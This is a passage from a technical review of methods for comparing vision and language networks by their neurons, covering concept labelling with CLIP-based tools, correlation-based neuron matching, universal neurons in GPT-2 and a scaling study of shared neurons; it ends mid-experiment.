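A threshold of 0.04 is stricter than the number suggests because a neuron's marked regions cover only about 0.5% of all positions, which limits the possible overlap. If a concept covers 5% of positions, a neuron that fires only within it can reach an overlap of at most 0.1. A concept that covers more than an eighth of all positions can never reach the threshold. On their project page, Bau and colleagues show example neurons from a ResNet for concepts such as "dog" and "train", with overlaps between about 0.09 and 0.29. Changing the threshold changed how many detectors they found in each network, but not how the networks ranked.

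People tested the automatic labels by judging whether each one described most of the image patches that activated its neuron most strongly. The test covered only neurons for which people had already agreed on an interpretation. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, people accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of labels written by other people. In the first layer, they accepted 82% of the human labels but only 37% of the automatic ones, partly because Broden has few words for the simple patterns that early neurons detect.

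### Labels from CLIP

Marking a new concept in thousands of images takes a lot of work. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) avoids this by using CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. CLIP turns images and text into vectors, and the dot product of an image's vector and a text's vector is larger when the text fits the image better. Any word can therefore be a candidate description of a neuron, and the probe images don't need labels. Oikarinen and Weng used the 20,000 most common English words as candidates.

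Their method uses CLIP to compute how well each word fits each probe image, records a neuron's average activation on each image, and picks the word that best fits the images with high activations. They tested several scores for this fit on the output neurons of a ResNet-50, where the right label is the name of the class. With the ImageNet validation images as probes and the 1,000 class names as candidates, cosine similarity between activations and CLIP's values found the right name for only 16% of the neurons. Their preferred score, soft weighted pointwise mutual information (SoftWPMI), found it for 95%.

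SoftWPMI asks how much better a word fits this neuron's images than it fits the images of other neurons. Let p(t | x) be the probability that CLIP gives to concept t for image x when choosing among all the candidates. Let m(x, k) be the degree to which image x counts as an example for neuron k. It falls from 0.998 for the image with the highest activation to 0.97 for the hundredth, and is zero for the rest. The fit between neuron and concept is the product

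F(t, k) = Πₓ [1 + m(x, k) · (p(t | x) − 1)]

An image that is certainly not an example contributes a factor of 1, and one that certainly is contributes p(t | x). With the settings that Oikarinen and Weng used, the score is then

score(t, k) = log F(t, k) − log F̄(t)

where F̄(t) is the average of F(t, j) over all neurons j in the same layer. Subtracting this baseline stops words that fit almost any photograph from winning everywhere.

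The baseline makes scores hard to compare across networks because it comes from the layer under study. A layer in which every neuron fitted "dog" equally well would give every neuron a score of 0 for "dog". Suppose that dog neurons have a fit for "dog" 1.5 times that of the other neurons. Each dog neuron scores 0.36 if they make up 10% of the layer, but only 0.14 if they make up 60%. With the threshold of 0.16 that Oikarinen and Weng recommend, we would find dog detectors in the first layer but none in the second. Few layers are likely to have most of their neurons detect one concept, but broad concepts such as "animal" could come closer to this extreme.

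The threshold is based on ratings of hidden neurons, which have no correct labels to check against. Two people judged whether each neuron's label matched the ten images that activated it most, for 50 neurons in each of five layers of a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-50. With "maybe" counted as half a match, the labels matched 65.5% of the time, and layer averages ranged from 41% to about 82%. The match rate averaged 75% for neurons that scored above the threshold of 0.16 and 53% for those below it. About 70% of the neurons in the ResNet-18 and 78% in the ResNet-50 scored above the threshold.

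A label that fits ten images well still leaves most of a neuron's behaviour undescribed. When Oikarinen and Weng looked beyond the top 0.1% of images to the top 1% and 5%, many of the images were only loosely related to the label. Labels for colours continued to fit better than labels for objects.

### Turning labels into a comparison

The most direct comparison is the overlap between two networks' sets of labels, which is the number they share divided by the number that appear in either. If we keep every label above the threshold instead of only the best one, the toy networks give the following results.

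| Threshold | Labels in A | Labels in B | Labels in C | Overlap of A and B | Overlap of A and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | All four | Dog, snow, grass | All four | 3/4 | 1 |
| 0.4 | Dog, snow | Dog, snow, grass | Dog | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| 0.6 | Dog, snow | None | Dog | 0 | 1/2 |

The threshold determines whether B or C is more like A. At a threshold of 0.6, A and B seem to share nothing, although B is only a rotated version of A. The overlap also doesn't depend on how many neurons have each label, so a network with one neuron labeled "dog" can match a network with 50.

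We can keep that information by calculating the share of a layer's neurons that detect each concept. Using a share rather than a count makes layers of different widths easier to compare. At a threshold of 0.4, half of A's neurons and both of B's detect "dog". Dogs therefore seem twice as prominent in B, although the two layers contain exactly the same information.

A third measure is the number of concepts per neuron, which is meant to detect polysemantic neurons. At the same threshold, it is one for each of A's neurons, two for each of B's, and one and zero for C's. But a neuron that responds to huskies may match "husky", "sled dog", "dog" and "animal", which would make it look polysemantic even though these are one concept at different levels of detail.

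Bau and colleagues used a simpler measure, counting the distinct concepts that had at least one detector. They found the most in ResNet, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet, and more in networks trained to recognise scenes than in those trained on ImageNet. Deeper designs therefore seemed to develop more neurons that match human concepts. Width may explain part of this, since AlexNet's last convolutional layer has only 256 neurons. When they widened that layer to 768 neurons and simplified the layers after it, the number of distinct concepts rose, but it hardly rose further at 1,024 or 2,048.

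Retraining AlexNet from different random weights gave similar counts, which suggests that the count is fairly stable. This doesn't show that the networks had the same concepts, since two lists of equal length can have no words in common. A lower count also doesn't necessarily mean fewer concepts. Adding batch normalization, which rescales each layer's activations during training, considerably reduced the number of detectors but slightly raised accuracy. Bau and colleagues suspect that batch normalization makes it easier for training to rotate the neuron axes. If so, the network may have kept its concepts but spread them over more neurons, as B does.

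Exact matching of words has a further problem: "hen" and "chicken" count as different concepts. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, avoid this by comparing vectors. For each neuron, they collect the images that activate it most, crop them to the parts responsible for the activation, and average their vectors in CLIP or a similar model. About 30 images per neuron were enough for a stable average on ImageNet. They can label a neuron by finding the nearest word vector, but they can also compare two networks without choosing words:

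S(M → N) = the average, over neurons in M, of the highest cosine similarity to any neuron in N

The score depends on the direction of comparison. If N has a close counterpart for every neuron in M, but also has many neurons with no close counterpart in M, S(M → N) will be high and S(N → M) lower. The measure can therefore show that one network contains another's concepts, which CKA can't do.

The method still depends on each neuron having one meaning. Suppose the toy images had the vectors (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), where the first coordinate stands for the animal and the second for the ground. Then a1 gets (1, 0), the average of the two dog images, and b1 gets (1, 1). The similarity is 0.71 both from A to B and from B to A. The neuron c2 fires on a dog on grass and a cat on snow, whose average is (0, 0), which has no direction. Real averages won't cancel so neatly, but the vector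 for a neuron that responds to lipstick and wild boars may not be close to the vector for either one.

Two features of the method also complicate comparisons between architectures. Adding neurons to N can raise the highest similarity but never lower it, so a wider layer tends to look more inclusive. The cropping technique wasn't available for vision transformers, so Dreyer and colleagues approximated it using enlarged activation maps.

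### Concept-Aligned Neurons

*CAN* (Li, Jeong and colleagues, 2024) presents Concept-Aligned Neurons, a visual tool that makes the most direct use of labels to compare architectures. The tool takes its scores from CLIP-Dissect but arranges the candidate words in a hierarchy using WordNet, a database that links each word to more general ones. For example, "husky" leads to "dog", then "animal", and eventually "entity". Li and colleagues added any missing general words to the candidates and scored every neuron against the full set.

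They report two quantities at each level of the hierarchy. Neuron coverage is the share of a layer's neurons that detect a concept, and concept coverage is the share of that level's concepts that a neuron detects. If both are low, neurons and concepts correspond roughly one to one. High neuron coverage suggests that the layer represents the concept redundantly or in fine detail, perhaps with different neurons for different breeds of dog. High concept coverage suggests that neurons are polysemantic. Keeping the levels separate prevents "husky" and "animal" from counting as two meanings of one neuron, although "husky" and "sled dog" may still be counted separately if they are at the same level.

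Li and colleagues count a neuron as detecting a concept if its SoftWPMI score for that concept is above 0.16. They also plot all the neurons of two networks on one map, where neurons with similar scores across concepts are close together. A cluster of neurons from only one network suggests that this network has a function the other lacks.

As a check, they compared an early and a late layer of the same ResNet-34. Most neurons in the early layer had high scores for colours, and that layer often had no detectors for specific objects such as musical instruments. This agrees with earlier findings on convolutional networks, including Bau and colleagues' results for AlexNet.

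They then divided ImageNet into 550 classes of artificial things, such as furniture and cooked food, and 450 classes of natural things, such as animals and plants, and trained a ResNet-50 on each. The network trained on natural classes had far more neurons for natural concepts. Some clusters contained neurons from both networks, but the specific labels differed. In a cluster about underwater scenes, the neurons from the "artificial" network had labels such as "snorkel" and "oxygen mask", while those from the "natural" network had labels such as "anemone fish", "sea slug" and "flatworm".

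The architecture comparison used a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, ViT-B/16. The transformer's neurons covered the concepts much more sparsely, so the average concept had a smaller share of neurons. Living things were an exception, with a share comparable to that in the ResNet. The transformer had relatively more neurons for dogs and water birds than for objects such as sports equipment. Another concept with a relatively large share in the transformer was "Senegal", which is hard to interpret as a visual property and may reflect the captions used to train CLIP.

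Finally, Li and colleagues compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with a robust one, using ImageNet validation images they had altered slightly to push each one towards an unrelated class. The ordinary network was 32% accurate on these images and the robust one 69%. No neuron in the ordinary network detected "seat", while the robust network had neurons for "barber chair" and "rocking chair". Some of the ordinary network's neurons had the labels "minibus" or "police van" for a picture of a cake. The comparison shows which concepts survive an attack, but not that the ordinary network lacks a concept of seats on normal photographs.

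Each of these case studies compares a single pair of networks, and Li and colleagues didn't repeat them with networks trained from other random starting weights. They therefore have no estimate of how much coverage would differ between two ResNet-50s trained in the same way. This probably matters little to the main result for the networks trained on artificial and natural classes, since a network that had hardly seen an animal would be unlikely to devote as many neurons to animals as one trained on natural classes. It matters more for finer differences, such as which dogs the transformer covers.

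I am more doubtful about the threshold.

The 0.16 threshold comes from ratings of two convolutional networks and no transformers. The scores also depend on the list of candidates, because CLIP's probabilities are spread over the whole list, and Li and colleagues used a different list. They took each neuron's highest activation in an image, whereas Oikarinen and Weng normally took the average. The ratings covered only each neuron's best label, while CAN applies the threshold to every concept, including lower-ranked ones. Li and colleagues acknowledge the need to calibrate the threshold across several models, but considered this beyond the scope of their work. They provide a slider for changing it.

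The baseline in SoftWPMI adds to this problem. If a few of the transformer's neurons fit a concept extremely well, they raise the layer's average, and neurons that fit it moderately well fall below the threshold. Coverage could then be sparser because the scores are more uneven, even if just as many neurons respond to the concept. Repeating the comparison at several thresholds, with one baseline for both networks, would help to separate these explanations.

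### How accurate the labels are

Two networks' labels might also differ because one network's labels are less accurate. *CoSy* (2024) is a benchmark that can test this without human raters. It uses an image generator to make pictures of what a label describes, then checks whether they activate the neuron more than ordinary photographs do. Its main score, the area under the curve (AUC), is the probability that a random generated picture activates the neuron more than a random photograph. A useless label would score about 0.5.

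*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) uses the same idea to search for labels. It starts with ImageNet class names that suit the neuron, plus a few random ones. Given the scores so far, a language model proposes a new concept, an image generator makes five pictures of it, and the neuron's average activation on them becomes the concept's score. After ten rounds, the language model also proposes a summary of the best three concepts, and the highest-scoring concept overall becomes the label. For one neuron, the search began with "pool table" and "dumbbell" and ended with "weightlifting". On average, a quarter of the final labels were not among the original class names, which suggests that fixed lists often lack the best description.

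They tested 100 late-layer neurons in each of several networks. DINOv3 in the table below is a transformer with the same architecture as ViT-B/16 but different training data. The correlation measures how well a label predicts a neuron's activations over a whole set of photographs. The prediction for each photograph is its similarity to the label, as computed by SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP.

| Network | AUC, LINE | AUC, CLIP-Dissect | Correlation, LINE | Correlation, CLIP-Dissect |
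|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (ImageNet) | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.057 | 0.041 |
| ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.081 | 0.033 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.026 | 0.007 |
| DINOv3 | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.032 | 0.009 |

CLIP-Dissect, the source of CAN's scores, was clearly less accurate on the transformers than on the ResNets. This weakens the finding that ViT-B/16 covers concepts more sparsely, because a method that often misses what a neuron responds to will also find fewer detectors. LINE's AUC was only slightly lower on the transformers, so many of the transformer's neurons seem to respond to something describable that CLIP-Dissect missed.

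Some of the difference between the architectures may still be real. Zaigrajew and colleagues also measured how far the generated pictures raised a neuron's average activation, in standard deviations of its activations on ordinary photographs. With LINE's labels, the increase was 5.3 for the ResNet-50 and 2.1 for ViT-B/16, so the transformer's neurons were less selective even for the best concepts the search found. This may be because single neurons matter less in the transformer, whose final output does not pass through a coordinate-wise ReLU like the one at the end of each ResNet block.

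The AUC figures probably overstate how good the labels are. A neuron that responds to all dogs will respond more to pictures of huskies than to random photographs, so "husky" would get a high AUC despite being too narrow. Zaigrajew and colleagues acknowledge that neither of the benchmark's two scores passes all the sanity checks in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025). LINE also has an advantage on this benchmark because both use the same image generator. When the researchers gave LINE a different generator, its AUC fell but stayed above those of the other methods.

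The correlations don't rely on generated pictures, but they are tiny. Even LINE's labels for the ResNet-50 explain only about 1% of the variance in the neurons' activations. A correct label could still have a low correlation, since most concepts appear in few photographs and SigLIP's similarities are noisy. I would therefore put more weight on how the correlations differ between methods than on their absolute size.

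The ranking of methods also depends on the measure. Describe-and-Dissect captions cropped images and has a language model summarise the captions. It had the lowest overall AUC of the four methods tested (0.76), but its correlation (0.041) was almost as high as LINE's (0.047). A software bug affected its results on the transformers, so its true scores may be somewhat higher.

A more direct test is to remove the labelled object from a photograph and see whether the neuron stops firing. Zaigrajew and colleagues used an image-editing model to run this test on a ResNet-50 trained on scenes. Erasing a volcano or a steam train reduced the activation of the neuron with that label to nearly zero. This is better evidence for a label than a list of matching photographs, because it separates the object from its usual surroundings. But the editing model sometimes failed to remove the object or left visible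 traces, and in those cases a failed test could be due to either a wrong label or a bad edit.

### Errors that two networks share

The same model labels both networks, so its errors are not independent, and they can create false similarities as well as hide real ones. If the errors were independent, they would mostly hide similarities, because with labels that are right 65.5% of the time, two neurons that detect the same thing would both get the right label only 43% of the time.

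CLIP tends to confuse a property with the things that usually have it. Oikarinen and Weng found an early-layer neuron labelled "zebra" that probably detects stripes, and one labelled "underwater" that probably detects blue. Another neuron responded to white backgrounds, which the method missed. Li and colleagues found that neurons for dogs often matched names such as "Tyson" and "Bailey", presumably because people caption photographs of their dogs with the dogs' names. If a stripe neuron in one network and a true zebra neuron in another both get the label "zebra", the comparison wrongly counts a shared concept. Relabelling both networks with a model trained on different data would expose some of these cases, though models that learn from similar captions may make similar mistakes.

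More flexible vocabularies reduce some errors but make the lists harder to compare. LINE labelled one DINOv3 neuron "hen" where other methods gave "chicken". Two runs of such a search on equivalent neurons could easily end with different phrases, so exact matching would underestimate what the networks share. LINE also always returns its best concept, however poor, so comparing networks with it would require a separate rule for leaving neurons unlabelled.

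Neurons with the same correct label can still respond to different things. In CAN's comparison of training data, both ResNet-50s had neurons labelled "sled dog". In the network trained on artificial objects, these neurons responded to working dogs together with their sleds. In the network trained on natural objects, they responded to sled dogs, malamutes and huskies, mostly photographed in residential areas. The label is reasonable for both, so any comparison of label sets would count it as shared. A photograph of a husky in a garden would probably activate the neurons in the second network much more than those in the first, but we would notice this only by comparing activations.

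## Matching neurons that respond to the same inputs

Comparing neurons by their activations requires no labels. Most such methods check every pair of neurons, one from each network, for activations that rise and fall together over many inputs.

### From activations to matched pairs

A researcher first runs both networks on the same inputs and records each neuron's activation at every position. The positions have to correspond, but two networks rarely divide an image in the same way. If one produces a 7 × 7 grid of activations per neuron and the other 14 × 14, the researcher can interpolate the smaller grid to match the larger. Language models pose a similar problem because they split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) at different points. Dravid and colleagues split the text only where both models have a token boundary, and average each neuron's activations within the resulting pieces.

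The next step is to compute the Pearson correlation for every pair of neurons. If neurons u and v have activations uₜ and vₜ at position t, with means ū and v̄ and standard deviations σᵤ and σᵥ over all T positions, then

r(u, v) = (1/T) Σₜ (uₜ − ū)(vₜ − v̄) / (σᵤ σᵥ)

The correlation lies between −1 and 1, and it stays the same if one network's activations are all ten times larger. Finally, the researcher keeps only mutual nearest neighbours, which are pairs in which each neuron correlates with its partner more than any other neuron in its own network does.

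For the toy networks, the correlations are as follows.

| | b1 | b2 | c1 | c2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1 | 0 |
| a2 | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0 | 0 |

Between A and B, no correlation exceeds 0.71 in absolute value. Between A and C, the two dog neurons match perfectly, and the other two neurons don't correlate with any neuron in the opposite network. If a match requires a correlation of at least 0.9, A shares one neuron with C and none with B. CKA, however, rates A as more similar to B than to C.

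The mutual-neighbour rule by itself has no such minimum. It could pair a1 with b2 and a2 with b1, both at 0.71. A little noise in the activations could also make it pair a2 with c2, which have nothing in common.

But the rule is less sensitive to stray inputs than a fixed minimum is. In the earlier example of a copy of A with one stray image, the correlation between the two dog neurons falls from 1 to 0.33. A minimum of 0.5 would reject the pair, but the two neurons are still each other's nearest neighbours because neither correlates nearly as strongly with any other neuron.

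### One-to-one, many-to-one and soft matching

Mutual nearest neighbours give a list of pairs but can leave some neurons unmatched. A single score for two whole layers has to account for those neurons too. *Convergent Learning* compared two methods. One-to-one matching pairs each neuron with a different neuron in the other network, choosing the pairs that give the highest total correlation. Many-to-one matching pairs each neuron in the first network with the most correlated neuron in the second, even if that neuron is already matched.

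One-to-one and many-to-one matching can give different results when networks use different numbers of neurons for the same thing. If one network has six neurons for human faces and the other has five, one-to-one matching leaves the sixth neuron with an almost unrelated partner, while many-to-one matching lets it share one of the five. In the first layer of the image classifiers that *Convergent Learning* studied, both methods gave most neurons the same partner. Where the partners differed, the one-to-one partner was often a much worse match.

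Many-to-one matching has its own weakness, because a wide layer tends to contain a neuron similar to any given one. If one network has only a dog neuron and another has only a snow neuron, their similarity is 0, but each gets a perfect score when compared with network A, which has both. *Soft Matching Distance* gives a similar example and proposes a score that avoids the problem.

In soft matching, a neuron can divide itself among several partners. If the layers have Nₓ and Nᵧ neurons, each neuron in the first has a weight of 1/Nₓ to give away, and each neuron in the second must receive a total of 1/Nᵧ. Let Pᵢⱼ be the weight that neuron i gives to neuron j, and rᵢⱼ their correlation. The score is the largest possible value of

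Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ rᵢⱼ

This is an optimal transport problem, like shipping goods from warehouses to shops at the lowest total cost. Standard software solves it efficiently. For layers of equal width, the best solution is a one-to-one matching, and the score is the average correlation of the matched pairs. The network with only a dog neuron now scores 0.5 against A, because half of its weight has to be matched to A's snow neuron.

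The table below adds network D, which contains both of A's neurons and a third, stronger one.

| Pair | Many-to-one, from A | Many-to-one, to A | Soft matching | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1 |
| A and C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A and D | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.16 |

Unlike CKA, matching shows that D contains everything in A, because correlation weights every neuron equally, regardless of its strength. The asymmetry of the many-to-one scores is useful here because it shows which network contains the other.

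But averaging brings back some of the ambiguity that matching was meant to remove. B scores higher than C, although it shares no neuron with A, because B's two moderate correlations have a higher average than C's one perfect correlation and one zero. Reporting the distribution of correlations is therefore more informative than reporting only their average.

Comparing networks with different architectures also requires choosing which layers to compare. *Convergent Learning* matched neurons only within corresponding layers of networks with the same design. *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport* (2025) computes the soft-matching cost for every pair of layers, then solves a second transport problem to determine how strongly each layer in one network corresponds to each layer in the other. A simpler alternative is to search all layers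 at once, as the work on Rosetta neurons below does.

### Networks that differ only in their random start

The natural baseline for testing whether architecture affects which neurons a network learns is the similarity between networks with the same architecture and training data. *Convergent Learning* trained four networks based on AlexNet on ImageNet, starting from different random weights. All four were about 59% accurate. The table gives the share of neurons in one network that had no counterpart in another with a correlation above 0.5.

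| Convolutional layer | Neurons without a match |
|---|---|
| 1 | 17% |
| 2 | 37% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 4 | 92% |
| 5 | 75% |

A correlation of 0.5 is a lenient standard because one neuron then accounts for only a quarter of the other's variance, but most neurons in the last three layers had no match that met it. The best matches in every layer were nearly perfect, so the networks reliably learned some features, while other features appeared in only one network, at least as single neurons.

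The choice of correlation probably matters little here. When the researchers used mutual information instead, which can also detect nonlinear relationships, seven of the eight best pairs in the first layer stayed the same. *Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (2018) criticised the study's methods as somewhat heuristic. That criticism was mainly about the methods for matching groups of neurons, which the table doesn't depend on.

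With thousands of candidates, a neuron could have a fairly similar match even if the neuron axes had no special role. To check for this, *Soft Matching Distance* also scored rotated layers, and the score fell steadily as the rotation increased.

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, used the same idea to test single neurons. They studied versions of GPT-2, a family of small language models, that other researchers had trained from five random starts. For each neuron in one model, they found the highest correlation with any neuron in each of the other four models, using activations on 100 million tokens of text. They then subtracted the highest correlation that remained after randomly mixing the neurons in each layer. They called a neuron universal if this difference, the excess correlation, averaged more than 0.5 over the four models.

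In the toy example, a1 has an average baseline of 0.45 over all rotations of a two-neuron layer. Its excess correlation is therefore 0.55 with C but only 0.26 with B.

Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT2-medium, about 1.3%, passed the test. The share was similar in Pythia-160M, from another family of language models, and higher, at 4.2%, in GPT2-small. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that no principle determines the threshold.

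In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) used a slightly different definition of universality and 5 million tokens. They found that the share of universal neurons in GPT2-small fell from 11.3% at a threshold of 0.4 to 5.7% at 0.5 and 2.4% at 0.6. The share at 0.5 was already 4.7% a quarter of the way through training. More than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next.

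The universal neurons also seem to be unusual in how they activate. In the models Gurnee and colleagues studied, they were inactive most of the time and occasionally fired very strongly, as expected of a neuron that detects a single, fairly rare property. Some responded to a particular letter, one responded when the previous token contained a comma, and another responded to medical writing. The inputs to the other neurons mostly followed a bell curve, which is more typical of a mixture of many small influences.

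Nandan and colleagues also tested whether the model needs its universal neurons. Setting them all to zero changed the model's predictions substantially, while setting all the other neurons to zero changed the predictions very little. Taken literally, this means that GPT2-small could make nearly the same predictions without about 94% of the neurons they examined. That would be a remarkable finding, and it needs independent confirmation before it can support the claim that shared neurons contribute most to the model's predictions.

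### Rosetta neurons across architectures

*Rosetta Neurons* (2023) was the first broad search for matching neurons across architectures, and it covered eight image models. Three were based on ResNet-50, one trained with class labels, one with captions and one without labels. Two were vision transformers (DINO-ViT and MAE), and three were image generators (BigGAN, StyleGAN2 and StyleGAN-XL).

The image generators used here create pictures from random numbers and can't take a photograph as input. The researchers therefore had a generator make 1,600 pictures, recorded its activations, and showed the pictures to the other models. They compared neurons from all layers and kept a pair if each neuron was among the other's five nearest neighbours. A generator neuron counted as shared by a group of models if it had a partner in every model. They then grouped generator neurons that were near neighbours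 of each other, so that several neurons for "face" would count as one concept.

A given set of models and pictures typically yielded about 50 concepts. The pictures often came from a single ImageNet class, such as one breed of dog, so this is not an estimate of everything the models share. For pictures of people holding a tench, a kind of fish, the concepts included the person's head, hand and shirt, and also contours, shading and skin tone. Nobody had labelled these concepts in advance, so people have to name them by looking at the results, and the obvious name can be wrong. One concept that looked like "hat" turned out to be "red" when the researchers generated new pictures to activate it.

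They also tested whether matched neurons carry corresponding information. They showed a photograph to one of the other models, then searched for the generator input that produced the most similar activations in the matched neurons. When the photograph showed a dog and the generator could make only cats, the result was a cat in the same pose. On 5,000 ImageNet photographs, adding the matches to an ordinary reconstruction method raised a standard measure of pixel accuracy from 14.0 to 15.4 decibels. The gain is modest but unlikely to come from chance correlations.

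The evidence for a match between a convolutional network and a transformer is indirect, because the study matched both to the generator, not to each other. In the toy example, b1 and b2 each have a correlation of 0.71 with a1, but their correlation with each other is 0. If two neurons both have a correlation of r with a third, their correlation with each other can be as low as 2r² − 1, which is positive only when r exceeds 0.71. The evidence for a shared concept is therefore convincing only if both neurons correlate strongly with the generator's neuron, and accepting any of the five nearest neighbours makes weak correlations more likely.

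### Counting matches in larger networks

Dravid and colleagues (2026), who include three of the four researchers behind *Rosetta Neurons*, study how the number of matches changes with network size. They use a stricter rule than *Rosetta Neurons* did, matching two neurons only if each is the other's nearest neighbour.

The newer study compared language models from the Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen-2.5 families on about 10 million tokens. These models had roughly 100 million to 30 billion parameters (weights) and 40,000 to 2 million neurons. For images, it compared three families of vision transformers (OpenCLIP, DINOv2 and Pixio) with diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise. The vision models had about 80 million to 5 billion parameters and up to 600,000 neurons. *Rosetta Neurons* had failed to find matches in diffusion models, which usually refine a picture over many steps.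 The newer study used one-step versions to generate 50,000 pictures across all ImageNet classes.

Each comparison paired two models of similar size. The number of matches grew as a power of the average number of neurons N:

number of matches = c · N^α

The exponent α was between about 0.5 and 0.7 for both language and images. Larger networks therefore share more neurons, but these make up a smaller fraction of the total. The table below shows the effect of having ten times as many neurons.

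| Exponent | Growth in matches | Matched share, relative to before |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 32% |
| 0.6 | 4.0 times | 40% |
| 0.7 | 5.0 times | 50% |

With an exponent of 0.6, going from 40,000 to 2 million neurons would multiply the number of matches by about ten, but the share of neurons with a match would fall to about a fifth of what it was.

The power laws fit very well, with an R² of around 0.99. This is weaker evidence for pairings such as Pythia with GPT-2, which have only three sizes, because almost any steady growth through three points looks like a power law. The similar exponents across different pairings are better evidence. The trend also held when the researchers counted only neurons shared by three families, and when they allowed more than one nearest neighbour in the matching rule.

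The procedure needs controls because it always finds some matches: the two neurons with the highest correlation across any two networks are always mutual nearest neighbours. If all the correlations were independent random numbers, about half of the neurons in two equally large networks would have a match. Dravid and colleagues ran the procedure on untrained networks and found few matches, with no consistent growth. They also took trained networks and shuffled the positions of one network's activations, so that each neuron kept the same set of values but no longer lined up with the other network's inputs. Only about 20 to 100 matches remained, again without a trend, so chance can't explain the growth.

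The choice of pictures had a moderate effect on the matches. Between OpenCLIP and DINOv2, generated pictures gave about 93% as many matches as real ones, and the overlap between the two sets of matches was about 0.8. The set of matches between OpenCLIP and a diffusion model became stable only as the number of pictures approached 50,000, which suggests that some of the matches in the 2023 study, which used 1,600 pictures, might have changed with more.

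Unlike its predecessor DINOv2, DINOv3 did not follow the law. Its number of matches did not grow steadily with size. Dravid and colleagues suspect the cause is an extra constraint in DINOv3's training, which keeps its intermediate representations close to those from earlier in training. They haven't tested this explanation, but the exception suggests that how a network learns can matter as much as its size.

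All the models in the scaling study, including the image generators, are transformers. The study compares different training data and objectives, but it doesn't show whether a convolutional network and a transformer share more neurons as they grow. Evidence that those two architectures share neurons still comes from other work, mainly *Rosetta Neurons*, which matches neurons through a generator.

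*Soft Matching Distance* provides some indirect evidence of a difference between architectures. It compared four image models with recordings of human brain activity. Weighted sums of neurons predicted the recordings about equally well for each architecture, but under soft matching, convolutional networks fitted the brain area for object recognition better than transformers did.

### A model of limited capacity

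Dravid and colleagues attribute the shrinking share of matches to concepts competing for neurons. They assume superposition, so not every concept can have its own neuron. They also assume that when concepts are ranked by how much they help the network reduce its errors, the importance of the r-th concept is proportional to r^(−β), where β is greater than 1.

For each concept, find the neuron that it dominates most. The isolation score sᵣ is the part of that neuron's variance due to the concept, divided by the part due to everything else. At a score of 1 the concept accounts for half of the variance, and at 9 it accounts for 90%. The model assumes that training chooses these scores to maximise

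Σᵣ r^(−β) · log(1 + sᵣ), subject to Σᵣ sᵣ ≤ κN

where N is the number of neurons and κ is a constant. The logarithm reflects diminishing returns, since isolating a concept further helps less when its neuron is already clean. The limit reflects the total variance of the activations, which the model assumes can grow only in proportion to the number of neurons.

At the best solution, a little more isolation must be worth the same for every concept that receives any, because otherwise the network could gain by shifting some from one concept to another. So r^(−β)/(1 + sᵣ) must be the same for all of these concepts. This gives

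sᵣ = (r₀/r)^β − 1

for concepts ranked above a cutoff r₀, and zero for the rest. Adding up the scores uses a total of roughly r₀^β/(β − 1), which has to equal κN. The cutoff therefore grows in proportion to N^(1/β), and so does the number of concepts above any fixed level of isolation. An exponent of 0.6 corresponds to β of about 1.7.

Isolation matters for matching because unrelated influences on a neuron are likely to differ between networks. If these influences are independent and the concept has the same isolation score s in both networks, the correlation between the concept's neuron in one network and its neuron in the other is s/(1 + s). A score of 1 gives a correlation of 0.5, and a score of 9 gives 0.9.

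Making the network ten times larger multiplies 1 + sᵣ by about ten for a given concept. A concept that started with a score of 1 then has a score of 19, and the correlation between its neurons rises from 0.5 to 0.95. The number of concepts below the cutoff also grows, and these concepts have to share neurons. Under this model, matched neurons should therefore become more monosemantic in larger networks while the rest become more mixed.

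The model is a plausible explanation of the power law, but the law is a weak test of the model. Dravid and colleagues don't measure the importance of concepts independently, so a suitable β can reproduce any exponent below 1. In their simulation with artificial neurons, the matching procedure recovered the predicted exponents, but they had built the predicted isolation scores into those neurons. The simulation therefore shows that the procedure can detect such a pattern, not that trained networks have it. The prediction that matched and unmatched neurons will diverge is a better test, because the power law alone doesn't imply it.

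### How selective the matched neurons are

For language models, Dravid and colleagues measured how strongly each neuron's output weights point towards each token in the vocabulary. They computed the excess kurtosis of these values, which is high when a few tokens stand out and zero for a bell curve. In Pythia, OPT and Qwen-2.5, the average kurtosis of matched neurons rose with model size, while that of unmatched neurons stayed near zero.

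No such vocabulary exists for vision models, so GPT-5.4, a language model that can read images, served as the judge. It was given the 20 images that activated a neuron most, with maps of where the neuron fired, and judged whether a single visual feature explained them all. In OpenCLIP, DINOv2 and the diffusion models, the share of neurons judged monosemantic rose with model size among matched neurons and fell among unmatched ones.

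As a check, GPT-5.4 predicted which of ten new pictures would activate a neuron, and it was right 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The judge is therefore noisy, but noise is unlikely to produce opposite trends in the two groups. A bigger limitation is that 20 pictures out of 50,000 give little information about a neuron's weaker activations.

The matched neurons also became more specialised in larger Pythia models. The texts that activated them most contained an increasing proportion of computer code and mathematics. All the Pythia models were trained on the same data, so extra code in the training data does not explain the increase. Randomly chosen unmatched neurons showed no comparable shift. This fits the capacity model, in which a larger network has enough capacity to isolate less important concepts.

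A final experiment tested whether a single matched neuron could pick out JavaScript from functions in six programming languages. Dravid and colleagues chose one matched and one unmatched neuron from the same layer of Pythia-6.9B, both of which had their strongest activations on general text when that text was JavaScript. They ranked the functions by each neuron's average activation and took the highest-ranked until they had as much text as the real JavaScript portion, about 16 million tokens. They then trained GPT2-1.5B further on each selection. Before this training, the model's perplexity on JavaScript was 6.73, where a lower value means better prediction.

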